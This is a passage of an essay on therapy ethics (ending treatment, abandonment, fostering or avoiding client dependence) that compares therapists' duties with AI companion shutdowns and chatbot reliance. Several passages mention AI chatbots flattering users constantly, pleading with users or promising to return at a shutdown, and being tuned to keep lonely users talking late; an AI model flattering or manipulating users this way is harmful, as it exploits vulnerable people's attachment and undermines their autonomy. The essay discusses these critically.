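Social workers may end services over an unpaid balance if they made the financial terms clear, the client is not an imminent danger to anyone, and they have discussed the consequences of not paying with the client. Owen's psychologist could probably meet similar conditions, since Owen has no plan to kill himself. But Barnett and Coffman consider it abandonment to stop treatment abruptly when a client can no longer afford it. According to Psychiatric Times, nobody expects psychiatrists to work unpaid for long, though courts, and especially juries, expect some generosity towards patients in crisis.

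An insurer's refusal to pay doesn't by itself justify ending care either. In *Wickline v. State of California*, a patient lost her leg after the public insurer Medi-Cal refused to pay for a longer hospital stay. The appeal court held that her doctor was ultimately responsible for her care and should have argued harder for the stay. Owen's psychologist should therefore appeal against the insurer's decision and, if that fails, offer some cheap or free sessions while arranging care at a low-fee clinic. The code's exception for payers' actions does not clearly excuse the psychologist from those sessions, because he can hold them without being paid.

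### Three AI services that people lost

Companies that run chatbots owe their users none of these professional duties, even when users treat a chatbot as a confidant or partner. In each case below, a company gave users at most about two weeks' notice before withdrawing something they relied on.

Soulmate was an app on which people created and messaged an AI companion, often as a romantic partner. In September 2023 its operator gave users about a week's notice that it would close on the 30th. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed several dozen users about the loss. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. Some tried to rebuild their companions on other apps.

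GPT-4o was a general-purpose OpenAI model that many ChatGPT users liked for its warm and often flattering manner. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed petitions to keep it, and some were upset that it would disappear the day before Valentine's Day.

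The Chinese shutdown affected far larger services. On 15 July 2026 ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down the custom personas that millions of users had built, ten days after announcing it, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). A national rule on chatbots that sustain emotional relationships took effect the same day. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its personas on 30 June. On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to daily for two years and come to see as a lover. Some parents of young children were relieved.

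### What an orderly shutdown would have required

By the standard for doctors, each company should have given users at least thirty days' notice. OpenAI could easily have done this because it chose its own date. The Chinese companies had more of an excuse. Regulators issued the rule on 10 April, 96 days before it took effect, but it was vaguely worded, and the companies may have spent much of that time working out whether it covered their personas. They could still have warned users in May that the personas might be withdrawn.

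A small companion app company that is running out of money may be unable to keep its servers on for another month. Therapy clients can also lose care suddenly if their therapist dies or falls seriously ill, and the American Counseling Association's draft code describes a "professional will" that sets out who will then look after clients and records. The company could prepare for closure by setting aside a month's running costs while it is still solvent.

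Pretermination counseling would be harder to copy. The company could explain the closure plainly, ask users what they had been using the service for, and suggest other sources of help. Leaving the goodbye to the companion would be risky, since a chatbot trained to please might plead with the user or promise to return. The company could also lower the daily time limit gradually during the notice period, although nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the loss easier or just prolongs it. The company should direct users who mention suicide to people who can help, and might keep their access open a little longer.

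ByteDance offered a kind of referral when it directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its own companion app. Counsellors who work for an organisation may not refer its clients to their private practices unless the organisation's policies explicitly allow it, and even then they must tell the clients about other options. By that standard, ByteDance should have listed competing apps and sources of human help alongside its own product. Just Security also reports that smaller companion apps kept running. Many users could therefore have found a replacement, though perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

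### Where the comparison with a therapist fails

A therapist normally ends treatment after judging how one client is doing. These companies ended a service for everyone at once, for commercial or legal reasons, without asking whether any particular user was ready. The closest case in therapy is a practice that closes because its owner retires, but even then the therapist knows which clients are fragile and can call them. A company with millions of users would have to use software to search very private conversations for signs of who is fragile.

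Many users also had no illness that needed treatment. A lonely man who loses an AI girlfriend may be as unhappy as a client whose therapist has vanished, but he has not necessarily lost care he needed, and under PRMS's test his feelings alone would not amount to abandonment. This suggests that short notice is unkind in most cases and dangerous in a few, though the company may have no easy way to tell which cases are dangerous.

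An AI persona can also be harder to replace than a therapist. Another therapist can treat the same panic attacks, but a woman who talks to a persona modelled on her dead mother doesn't want a different character. Unlike a therapist, though, software can be copied, so a company could let her download the persona's description and their old conversations and load them into another service. It is less clear whether this would be good for her, since an orderly ending in therapy prepares the client to live without the helper, and a copy would let her avoid doing so.

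The comparison is least useful when the service is harmful. A therapist who realises that a technique is hurting a client can drop it at once and spend the remaining sessions on ending the therapy. If a chatbot harms users by constantly flattering them, the company can't remove the flattery without removing what users are attached to, and every extra week of notice exposes them to more of it. In that case the company should close the service to new users on the day of the announcement, and give existing users a shorter notice period with more human help.

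## The view that the aim is a client who can manage alone

Many therapists think preparation for the ending should begin in the first session, because they see the point of therapy as teaching clients to do without it. On this view, therapy has succeeded when clients can handle the problem themselves, including when it comes back. Defenders point out that a weekly client has only one hour a week with a therapist, who may retire, move away or raise fees. Clients can use the skills they have learned at any hour, including after their insurer stops paying for sessions.

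### The clause that left the counsellors' code

Under rule A.1.b of the American Counseling Association's 1995 code, counsellors were to encourage clients' growth and "avoid fostering dependent counseling relationships". The association dropped this rule from its next code, which took effect on 1 July 2005. It moved the part about growth into the introduction to Section A, where the sentence ended with "promote formation of healthy relationships". Introductions in that code describe what counsellors should aspire to, so the replacement had less force than the old rule. The association did not restore the clause about dependence in its 2014 code or its 2026 draft.

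The reason for the deletion is unclear. *Highlights of the 2005 ACA Code of Ethics* (Glosoff and Kocet, 2006), by two members of the task force that wrote the code, does not mention the deletion. It reports that the association had asked for special attention to cultural issues, and some cultures value independence much less than others. The task force also stopped treating all contact outside sessions as suspect. For these reasons, its members may have found an unqualified warning against dependence too blunt, or they may have thought the rules on termination already covered dependence.

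Those rules don't fully cover dependence. Suppose a client's anxiety improves every month, but her counsellor encourages her to ring him before each decision at work. She still needs help and is benefiting, so he has no clear duty to end the counselling. But he could be making her less able to decide things alone, and the old clause would have given her grounds for a complaint.

Some state rules still contain the clause. The Alabama Board of Examiners in Counseling's *Code of Ethics and Standards of Practice* applies it to licensed professional counsellors in almost the original words. Maryland's wording is firmer, and under the Code of Maryland Regulations' *The Counseling Relationship* a counsellor "may not" foster dependent relationships. That rule dates from 2001 and was still in force in January 2025. The ban comes directly after the one on abandoning clients.

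Addiction counselling has kept the clause too. The Arkansas State Board of Examiners of Alcohol and Drug Abuse Counselors adopted it in its *Code of Ethics* (2004), nine months before the national association dropped it. ASACB (2022), a certification body for addiction counsellors, combines the clause with introductory wording from the newer national codes. Its drafters had evidently seen a version without the clause, so they probably kept it on purpose.

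Other rules forbid exploiting a client's dependence, which is different from encouraging it. The Kentucky Board of Licensed Professional Counselors' *Code of ethics* forbids counsellors to "exploit the trust and dependency of a client". A counsellor who borrows money from a devoted client breaks that rule, but one who wants the client to call him before every decision may not be breaking it if he gains nothing from the calls.

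### Ontario and the coaching codes

Ontario's regulator, CRPO, states the view most plainly. Its *Unnecessary Treatment* describes it as an important goal of therapy to "foster independence and autonomy from therapy". But this sentence is in the background to the standard, and the standard itself requires only a reasonable prospect of benefit. A therapist whose client keeps benefiting and never becomes independent could still comply. The background may have some influence in a complaint, because CRPO warns that it can use any of its publications to judge whether a therapist has met professional standards.

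Coaches have more reason than therapists to aim for independence, since their clients are not supposed to be ill. The current Global Code, which EMCC Global and its fellow signatories completed in December 2025, requires coaches to keep the length of the work appropriate to the client's goals and to "actively promote" the client's "independence, self-reliance and sense of empowerment". An earlier text, the University of New Mexico's *The Global Code of Ethics*, also required members to "avoid any relationship of dependency". The current version omits that phrase, so the coaching bodies have dropped the ban, as the counsellors did, but kept a duty to build independence.

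A duty to promote independence may be more workable than a ban on dependence. To enforce a ban, a complaints panel has to decide whether the client is dependent and whether the coach caused it. Under a duty to promote independence, the panel can look at what the coach did, such as whether he taught the client to plan her own week or planned it for her. But a coach can take such steps with a client who is becoming increasingly dependent.

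The standards in the *ICF Code of Ethics* (2024), published by the International Coaching Federation, the largest coaching association, do not mention client dependence. Coaches must respect everyone's right to end the coaching at any point, subject to the agreement, and must watch for changes in the value the client is getting and discuss them. The federation's official guidance, *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), adds that coaches should set up regular reviews with the client and should disengage if the value is no longer consistent. They may offer a closing session but must not press the client to attend.

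These provisions protect a client's freedom to leave, but they don't ensure that she can cope afterwards. Under the guidance, coaches should encourage a client whose coaching has ended to seek another coach or professional, especially when she and the coach agree that she would benefit. So a client could pass from coach to coach for ten years without any of them breaching the code.

### How therapists build independence

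Cognitive behavioural therapy is the clearest example of a treatment designed to leave clients able to manage without it. Therapists teach clients to notice and test the thoughts and habits that maintain a problem, and to try alternatives. They often describe the aim as helping clients to become their own therapists.

Ruth, an invented client, is a 44-year-old teacher in her third episode of depression. In the second session she says that a complaint from a pupil's parent proves she is no good at her job. Her therapist draws three columns on a sheet of paper and leads her through listing the thought, the evidence for it and the evidence against it. By the sixth session Ruth is filling in the sheets at home and bringing in the ones she got stuck on. By the twelfth she chooses what to discuss, and he mostly asks what she has already tried.

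Homework, the work Ruth does between sessions, gives her practice in the places where she will need the skill, such as the staff room after a bad lesson. *Meta-analysis of homework effects in cognitive and behavioral therapy* (Kazantzis, Whittington and Dattilio, 2010) found that clients whose therapy included homework did better than clients whose therapy did not. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which is moderate and large enough for many clients to notice.

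Towards the end, Ruth and her therapist write a relapse-prevention plan. It lists her early signs: not answering her sister's messages and marking books at two in the morning. It also sets out what she will do in the first week (go back to the sheets, restart her Saturday swim) and when she should call her doctor. The plan distinguishes a lapse, such as a bad fortnight, from a relapse, because Ruth is less likely to give up if she expects some lapses.

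Fading means reducing help step by step as the client becomes able to do without it. Ruth's therapist stops suggesting answers, then stops prompting her to look for them, and then spaces out the sessions. Booster sessions follow the main treatment, perhaps at one, three and six months, to check whether she is still using what she learned. Gearing and colleagues (2013) pooled 53 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy for young people and found larger and more lasting gains in programmes with boosters. But they were mostly comparing different programmes, and those with boosters may have been better in other ways.

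### Why it matters who gets the credit

The psychologist Albert Bandura supplied much of the theory behind these methods. In *Self-efficacy* (1977), he argued that treatments change behaviour largely by changing people's belief that they can carry out a particular action, which he called self-efficacy. This is narrower than general self-confidence, since Ruth may be sure that she can teach a class but also sure that she cannot face an angry parent. It also differs from believing that an action would work. Ruth may accept that a calm reply would settle the matter but doubt that she could manage one.

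Bandura named four sources of self-efficacy: a person's own successes, watching others succeed, persuasion, and how the person interprets bodily signs such as a racing heart. He thought a person's own successes were the strongest source, but that they count for less when the person attributes them to outside help. If Ruth gets through a parents' evening with her therapist's script in her hand, she may credit the script rather than herself. Fading is meant to leave her with successes she can credit only to herself.

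Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos tested this idea in a 1975 experiment on adults who were afraid of snakes. A therapist first helped all of them to handle a snake. Some then also practised without the therapist's help, and they were later bolder with an unfamiliar snake and more confident of coping than the others.

In a later experiment, *The effect of attributional processes concerning medication taking on return of fear*, Powers, Smits, Whitley and colleagues (2008) treated people with a strong fear of enclosed spaces and gave some of them an inert pill as well. Afterwards, they told some of the pill-takers that it was a sedating herb that had probably made the treatment easier, others that it was a stimulant that had probably made it harder, and the rest that it had no effect. Fear returned in 39% of those who believed the pill had helped and in none of the other pill-takers. The groups were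 small and the follow-up was short, but only the explanation differed between them. A therapist who accepts all the credit for a client's recovery might therefore be doing some harm.

Teachers have a parallel idea. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, watched a tutor help 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. They called her help scaffolding, because it let the children do what they could not yet do alone. When Wood and other colleagues later compared four ways of teaching a similar task, children did best alone afterwards if the tutor had given more help after each failure and less after each success.

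The evidence that fading itself improves learning is weaker than its popularity suggests. Belland, Walker, Kim and Lefler (2017) pooled 144 studies of software that supports students in science and mathematics. The support helped, but programs that faded or otherwise adjusted it did not do significantly better than programs that left it unchanged. This may be because a fixed schedule withdraws help too early from some students and too late from others. Ruth's therapist can see when Ruth is ready and reduce help then, instead of following a timetable.

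### Whether the gains last

Some of the best evidence comes from depression, where relapse is common and researchers can compare therapy with drugs. *Prevention of relapse following cognitive therapy vs medications in moderate to severe depression* (Hollon, DeRubeis, Shelton and colleagues, 2005) followed 104 people who had improved during 16 weeks of treatment. Those who had received cognitive therapy stopped regular sessions and had at most three booster sessions over the next year. The researchers randomly assigned those who had taken antidepressants either to continue or to switch to a placebo without knowing it.

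| Treatment during the following year | Relapsed within the year |
|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy ended, up to three boosters | 30.8% |
| Antidepressants continued | 47.2% |
| Antidepressants replaced by placebo | 76.2% |

The gap between ended therapy and continued medication could easily be chance, but the gap between ended therapy and ended medication is too large to be easily explained that way. Clients seem to have kept some benefit from therapy that patients did not keep from the drugs. But coming off antidepressants may itself bring on symptoms, which would make therapy look better by comparison. The study also followed only people who had improved, and therapy may have worked for a different kind of person than the drugs did. A pooled analysis of nine trials with 506 patients (Cuijpers and colleagues, 2013) had much the same result, so the finding does not depend on one unusual trial.

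Outlasting the effect of a discontinued drug is a fairly low standard, though. *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression* (Vittengl, Clark, Dunn and Jarrett, 2007) pooled 28 studies of 1,880 adults. After cognitive therapy ended, 29% of those who had responded became depressed again within one year and 54% within two. Continuing the therapy at a lower intensity reduced relapse. A therapist who told Ruth that she was now equipped for life would be promising too much, particularly after three episodes.

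It is also uncertain whether clients stay well because of the skills they learned. Vittengl and colleagues found similar relapse rates after other psychotherapies designed for depression, some of which put much less weight on teaching techniques. Clients may keep their gains because they repaired a marriage or went back to work during treatment, rather than because they still fill in thought records.

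Strunk, DeRubeis, Chiu and Alvarez (2007) examined 35 people from Hollon's trial who had responded to cognitive therapy. They scored how well each person could answer negative thoughts in imagined situations, and raters checked session recordings for signs that the person used the methods independently. People with higher scores on either measure were less likely to relapse over the following year, even after the researchers accounted for how depressed people were when therapy ended.

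Crane and colleagues (2014) studied 99 people with repeated depression who took an eight-week course that teaches meditation alongside cognitive therapy. Participants recorded how often they meditated at home. Those who meditated on at least three days a week during the course were almost half as likely to relapse over the next 12 months as those who practised less.

Practising alone therefore predicts fewer relapses, at least in these two groups. Neither study shows that the practice prevented them, because neither assigned practice at random. Someone with a steady job and a supportive partner may find it easier both to meditate and to stay well. Crane and colleagues also counted practice during the course, when a teacher still expected it, so their result is weak evidence about people who continue for years unprompted. A trial that asked a random half of recovered clients to keep practising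 would be a better test. Until then, the experiments on fear make it reasonable to think that independent practice helps somewhat, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### The argument from autonomy

Some defenders of this view would want clients to become independent even if independence did nothing to prevent relapse. They hold that adults have an interest in running their own lives, and that a good helper leaves them more able to do so. If a therapist keeps supplying answers, a client may make better decisions but become less able to make them alone.

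The codes do not quite commit therapists to this view. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code defines autonomy as "fostering the right to control the direction of one's life". People can control their lives with a lot of help, as a minister with forty advisers may, and someone who never asks for help may be acting out of fear. The association's 2026 draft also lists "interdependence with the community" among the counsellor's virtues, so its drafters do not seem to regard managing alone as an ideal. Marian, the contented client who liked her Thursday sessions, could say that she was exercising her autonomy by continuing to come.

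A more careful version of the argument is consistent with all of this. In this version, independence matters because it makes leaving a real option. Staying is a choice for Marian if she could manage perfectly well without her psychologist. But if she would fall apart without him, she will stay whether or not the sessions are good, and she has little power to object when he raises his fee or starts arriving late. A therapist who accepts this version has to make sure that his clients could leave, and can then let them decide. Most therapists could accept this reasoning, including those who see clients for years.

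### Independent and still unwell

A client can stop depending on a therapist and still be ill. Ruth, a hypothetical client, stops therapy in June, never contacts her therapist again and tells her sister she is fine. By November she has stopped swimming and goes to bed at seven. She relies on nobody, and a service that counted only whether clients came back would record her as a success.

Therapy can also bring lasting gains without making people well. Wiles, Thomas, Turner and colleagues (2016) followed up a trial of 469 people whose depression had not responded to antidepressants. Half had been offered 12 to 18 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy on top of their usual care. Almost four years after joining the trial, the therapy group averaged 19.2 on a standard depression questionnaire and the others 23.4. The benefit had lasted, but the therapy group's average was only just below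 20, where moderate depression starts on that scale. Only 248 people answered, and those who did not may have been doing worse.

The aim has to be a client who is well without the therapist, or at least as well as she would be with one. Independence alone is not enough, because a therapist could achieve it through neglect, by teaching clients nothing and discharging them all after four sessions. Therapists can only find out whether clients stay well by checking on them some months after the help ends, and the makers of an AI coach would have to do the same.

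Praise for self-reliance may delay a client's return. If Ruth thinks that needing more therapy means she failed the first time, she may wait until she can't get out of bed. Her relapse plan should include her therapist's number and a date by which she will call if the swimming and the sheets haven't helped. Some people with severe or recurring illness will never do as well alone as with regular help, and independence is the wrong goal for them.

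## The view that lasting reliance can be acceptable or useful

Ruth, the teacher in her third episode of depression, might stay well if she saw her therapist once a month for years. Defenders of lasting reliance think neither of them would be doing anything wrong. Psychoanalysts and attachment theorists hold that clients must rely on a therapist for a time before they can do without one. Psychiatrists point to illnesses that return when treatment stops. Others argue that adults may choose the support they like, and that nobody is self-sufficient.

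These arguments justify different lengths of treatment. The psychoanalytic argument supports long treatment that still ends, and the psychiatric one supports treatment for as long as the risk of illness lasts. Only the argument from choice would support someone like Marian continuing her Thursday sessions when nothing is wrong with her.

### Reliance as a stage of treatment

Patients in psychoanalysis traditionally come several times a week, often for years. Analysts expect them to start feeling towards the analyst what they once felt towards someone else, usually a parent, and call this transference. A man who grew up afraid of his father's temper may come to dread his analyst's silences. The analyst does not try to prevent this, because the two of them can examine the old pattern as it recurs between them. The patient should need the analyst less once he understands what he wanted from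 the analyst. On this account, if the analyst discouraged all reliance from the first week, they would have little to examine.

Late in life, Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, asked in *Analysis Terminable and Interminable* (1937) whether an analysis has a natural end. He gave two practical conditions for stopping. The patient should no longer suffer from symptoms, anxieties and inhibitions, and the analyst should judge that enough has been understood for the illness not to return. The second condition requires the analyst to make a prediction, and Freud had already made one that proved badly wrong.

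The patient was Sergei Pankejeff, a rich young Russian whom analysts call the Wolf Man after a childhood dream about wolves. Pankejeff (1971), in *My Recollections of Sigmund Freud*, dates his first meeting with Freud to 1910. He arrived in Vienna helpless, with a private doctor and an attendant. Within a few years he had recovered much of his independence, but then he stopped improving. Freud thought that Pankejeff found the treatment too comfortable to want to finish it, and told him that the coming year would be the last, whatever they achieved. Once Pankejeff came to believe this, he produced the memories Freud had been waiting for, and when he left in the summer of 1914 Freud considered him permanently cured.

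Pankejeff came back towards the end of the war as a penniless refugee, and Freud treated him for a few more months. He fell ill several more times over the next 15 years, and each time Freud's pupil Ruth Mack Brunswick ended the attack with a short course of treatment.

Freud concluded that a deadline, which he called a "blackmailing device", works if the analyst picks the right moment. But he thought it left some of the patient's problems buried, and that an analyst who extends a deadline loses the patient's trust. Opponents of lasting reliance can point out that Pankejeff's treatment stalled because he was comfortable, and that a deadline restarted it. Defenders can reply that he needed more treatment after the forced ending, and then managed for years with occasional help. The case is limited evidence for either side, since Freud was judging his own work and Pankejeff had lost his home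 and fortune between treatments.

Another of Freud's patients had been unable to walk since puberty because of pains in her legs. Nine months of analysis cured her, and for at least 12 years she supported her family through disasters and money troubles. Then she had a hysterectomy, fell ill again and never recovered. Freud suspected she would have stayed well without the operation. He doubted that analysts could protect patients against troubles that had not yet arisen, and he advised analysts themselves to go back into analysis every five years or so without feeling ashamed. But he denied that analysis was endless and recalled patients to whom he had said a permanent goodbye, so his views support returning to analysis more than staying in it indefinitely.

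John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, gave therapists a different reason to accept reliance. His theory began with how young children use their parents. A toddler in a park, for example, tends to wander further when a trusted parent is sitting nearby. Bowlby thought that adults also explore from a "secure personal base" and return to it from time to time (quoted in Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*). He wanted therapists to provide such a base while clients looked at painful parts of their lives.

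If Bowlby was right, accepting someone's reliance should make that person more independent. The psychologist Brooke Feeney tested this with couples in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), and found that people whose partners responded well to their needs tended to function more independently. That could also be because confident people find responsive partners more easily. The finding may not apply to therapy either, since therapists expect the relationship to end and partners usually don't.

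The idea that reliance is a stage can be used to excuse treatment of any length, because an analyst can always say that the patient has not finished working through it. Bowlby's picture at least suggests a way to check, by looking at whether the client does more on their own between visits as the months pass. Ines, who grew attached to her therapist but drove to work all August without her, would pass this check, while a client who brings the same decision to every session for two years would fail it.

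### What researchers find when they measure reliance

Until recently, few researchers had measured how much clients rely on their therapists. In *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) developed an 18-item questionnaire to measure reliance on a therapist or treatment, which they call "care dependency". It covers needing the therapist's guidance, dreading the end of contact, and believing that only this therapist or treatment can help. They tested it on 742 outpatients in the Netherlands, a quarter of whom had had more than 173 sessions. The average score was 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

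Patients who scored higher on reliance had better working relationships with their therapists, though the researchers had expected worse ones. The correlations were about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Higher scorers also had somewhat more symptoms and lower morale, with correlations of about 0.2. People who are more ill may need their therapists more, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

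Geurtzen and colleagues also tried questions about emotional closeness to the therapist, but dropped them because they seemed to measure a normal, healthy bond. Patients who felt closer had slightly fewer symptoms. Feeling close to a therapist therefore seems to be different from feeling unable to cope without one, and a service that treated closeness as a warning sign would flag the wrong clients as dependent.

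Following patients over time helps show more clearly whether reliance does harm. Glanert and colleagues studied 100 people in an eight-week day programme for depression in Germany. Care dependency and depression both fell during treatment, so reliance does not simply build up the longer people are in therapy. Patients who saw no alternative to their treatment tended to be more depressed, but the link was weak. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for this belief went with an increase of less than half a point on a depression scale that runs to 27. The other parts of the dependency questionnaire had no clear link to depression in the main analysis. Needing contact with the therapist was linked to depression once the researchers left out 12 patients with a history of conditions such as bipolar disorder, and needing guidance was linked to it only when they added 75 patients from an earlier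 group.

Other studies have mixed findings on whether reliance is harmful. *Care dependency may help and hurt psychological treatment*, another Dutch study, followed 136 students who received therapy from fellow students as part of their training. According to Glanert and colleagues, it found no significant link between reliance and outcome. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* reports that hospital patients with chronic depression did worse if they said they depended on their therapist. But 61% of these patients had personality disorders, which may explain both the reliance and the poor results.

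Some therapists do regard dependence as a harm. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 74 clinicians in Sweden. A few mentioned patients who became dependent on the therapist or on therapy, and they particularly blamed long treatments. Only about 5% of the clinicians invited took part, and nearly all of them practised cognitive or behavioural therapy, which is usually short. Psychoanalysts might well have answered differently.

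None of these studies measured how well patients functioned without help. The questionnaire records what patients believe about their need for help, and a patient who says only her therapist can help may be mistaken, or may live in a county with one therapist, as Owen does. So the studies can't show whether therapy made anyone dependent in the strict sense, but they make it hard to argue that heavy reliance is in itself a sign of bad therapy.

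### Illnesses that come back

Maintenance therapy continues after a client has recovered, usually with less frequent sessions, to prevent another episode. Interpersonal therapy, which treats depression by working on relationships and life changes, sometimes includes a maintenance phase. *Effectiveness of interpersonal psychotherapy in comparison to other psychological and pharmacological interventions* lists partial improvement, a history of recurrent depression and unwillingness to take medicine among the reasons for adding one. Ruth's history of depression would be enough to qualify her. Canadian treatment guidelines, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, also endorse maintenance psychotherapy to prevent relapse.

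In one of the more informative trials, *Preventing depressive relapse and recurrence in higher-risk cognitive therapy responders*, Jarrett, Minhajuddin, Gershenfeld and colleagues (2013) studied 241 people with recurrent depression who had improved in cognitive therapy but whose recovery seemed unstable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to ten more sessions over eight months, an antidepressant or a placebo pill. About 18% of the therapy group and 18% of the antidepressant group relapsed during those months, compared with 33% of the placebo group.

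On these figures, a therapist would have to continue with about seven such clients to prevent one relapse. That is 70 sessions, or roughly $10,000 at $150 each. An insurer might find this expensive, but Ruth might not if her last episode kept her off work for two terms.

The main objection to maintenance therapy is that the extra sessions seem to have protected people mostly while they lasted. Jarrett and colleagues followed people for two more years after the treatments ended, and the groups no longer differed significantly. A critic could say that the sessions taught clients little they could use alone, while a defender could say that therapists should not have stopped the sessions. The trial can't settle this because it didn't include a group who carried on. It also didn't test a cheaper plan in which clients stop and call when the early signs return.

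Continued sessions may also protect people less than medication does. *Three-year outcomes for maintenance therapies in recurrent depression* (1990), by Frank, Kupfer, Perel and colleagues, reports on 128 patients who had recovered on a combination of interpersonal therapy and the antidepressant imipramine. Monthly interpersonal therapy modestly delayed the next episode in patients who had stopped the drug, but staying on a full dose worked much better. The case for continuing sessions is therefore stronger for a client who can't or won't take medication than for one who is willing to take it.

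The need for maintenance may also depend on the kind of therapy. Cognitive therapy continues to protect many clients after it ends. When the trial protocol *Effectiveness, relapse prevention and mechanisms of change of cognitive therapy* appeared in 2011, researchers had tested the long-term effects of interpersonal therapy only by continuing it. If a client relapses whenever sessions stop, her therapist should consider whether a different treatment would better prepare her to manage alone before deciding that she needs him permanently.

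A relapse after Ruth's monthly sessions end would not show that they had made her dependent. Her depression had come back before, and the sessions may only have been holding it off, as glasses correct short sight without causing it. The sessions would have made her dependent if she had stopped using her own methods because she could always save a problem for the next appointment. Her therapist could check by asking what she did between appointments.

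#### Long psychodynamic therapy

Psychodynamic therapy grew out of psychoanalysis and looks for the causes of present problems in past relationships and unconscious feelings. Its defenders often say deep-rooted problems need more than the 12 to 20 sessions many services offer. Fonagy, Rost, Carlyle and colleagues (2015) tested this at the Tavistock clinic in London, in *Pragmatic randomized controlled trial of long-term psychoanalytic psychotherapy for treatment-resistant depression*. The 129 participants had been depressed for at least two years, and at least two earlier treatments had failed. About half were offered 18 months of weekly therapy on top of their usual care.

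| Outcome | Long-term therapy | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly recovered when therapy ended | 32% | 24% |
| At least partly recovered two years later | 30% | 4% |
| Fully recovered two years later | 15% | 4% |

The difference when therapy ended could easily have been due to chance. It grew later because most of the recoveries in the usual-care group did not last, while the therapy group held steady. That is impressive for people whom other treatments had failed, although 70% of the therapy group had still not recovered even partly.

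The comparison group received far less of a therapist's time, which makes it hard to say why the therapy worked. The benefit may have come from the psychoanalytic method or from regular hours with any attentive professional. The trial also didn't compare 18 months of therapy with six months. Because therapy stopped on schedule and the advantage appeared afterwards, the result favours long treatment over short treatment, but a therapist could not use it to justify open-ended treatment, such as a client's sixth year.

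### Choosing to go on

The argument from choice doesn't depend on these benefits. It applies to any client who, like Marian, knows that her treatment is finished and still wants to come. Under the codes, psychologists should still end therapy in such cases, but some critics would question the ideal of self-sufficiency that makes her Thursday sessions seem like a problem.

The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut argued in *How Does Analysis Cure?* (1984) that people need others to steady and encourage them throughout life, and can no more give this up than they can give up oxygen. He thought healthy people rely on others in more mature ways. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that everyone depends on others in childhood, illness and old age, and that moral philosophers had largely ignored this. Clinicians may be more uneasy about dependence than the people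 around their patients. *Defining what a 'carer' is and the role they play* reports that, in discussions about family carers in mental health care, many clinicians and some patients disliked the idea of a patient depending on a carer, while others accepted it as a temporary need.

These arguments are a good answer to the view that a healthy adult needs nobody, but they are less convincing in Marian's case. People usually rely on several friends and relatives, and help them in return, so they can lose one without losing all their support. A therapist's help goes only one way and may end when he retires. Kohut's comparison with oxygen is a reason to have a more secure source of support than a single paid professional.

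#### People with nobody else

Some people who rely on chatbots argue more simply that they have no better option. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions about using chatbots for support. They found that people valued having a listener that was always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and not having to worry about being a burden. People used chatbots to work through feelings and rehearse difficult conversations, sometimes in place of friends or therapists. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that such use can express a person's autonomy, since people also use companions to seek connection and develop their identity.

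Colin, an invented user, is 70 and looks after his wife, who has dementia. The local carers' group meets on Wednesday afternoons, when he can't leave her. He talks to a chatbot most nights after she falls asleep, usually about what went wrong that day. The chatbot compares poorly with a good friend, but no friend is free at eleven at night. He has already cried to his daughter twice this month, so for now his alternative to the chatbot is watching television.

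This is a good defence of what Colin does tonight, but a weaker one of the next five years, because he may not always lack alternatives. Someone could sit with his wife on Wednesdays, but if the chatbot has made the evenings bearable, he may be less likely to ask. People can also be wrong about having nobody. Glanert and colleagues found that the belief that nothing else would help was the part of care dependency most consistently linked to worse depression. Reddit posts can't show how often users are right about having nobody, since Huang and colleagues warn that the people who write them may not represent other users.

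### When reliance becomes objectionable

A person's choice doesn't justify lasting reliance if the helper hides something that would change the person's mind. Marian can't choose to continue after recovery if her psychologist lets her believe she is still ill. Freud, who was willing to treat people for years, held that analysis "precludes any kind of sham or deceit".

Colin already knows he is talking to software, so he would learn nothing from a notice about it. He may not know whether the company adjusts the chatbot's replies to keep him talking past midnight. Teo and colleagues also point out that people attribute human qualities to chatbots involuntarily, so a user can be misled about how much a chatbot cares for him even when the company has told him the truth.

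A therapist can exploit a client even when nothing is hidden. Raising the fee because a client has become unable to leave is exploitative, though charging for help is not in itself. The gain can also be something other than money, such as reputation. Pankejeff was still giving interviews in the 1970s, and *The Case of the Wolf Man* quotes him as saying, "I am the most famous case." Analysts had built reputations partly on studying him, so they had reasons to stay interested in him that had little to do with his health.

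Teo and colleagues use the term "intimacy capitalism" for companies making money from intimate relationships that they also shape. They argue that the relationship itself can make users vulnerable. A customer who made a sensible decision to sign up for a chatbot in January may be unable to face an evening without it by June. The January agreement would then be a poor guide to what the customer would accept in June, and a company that wanted to respect the customer's choice would have to ask again.

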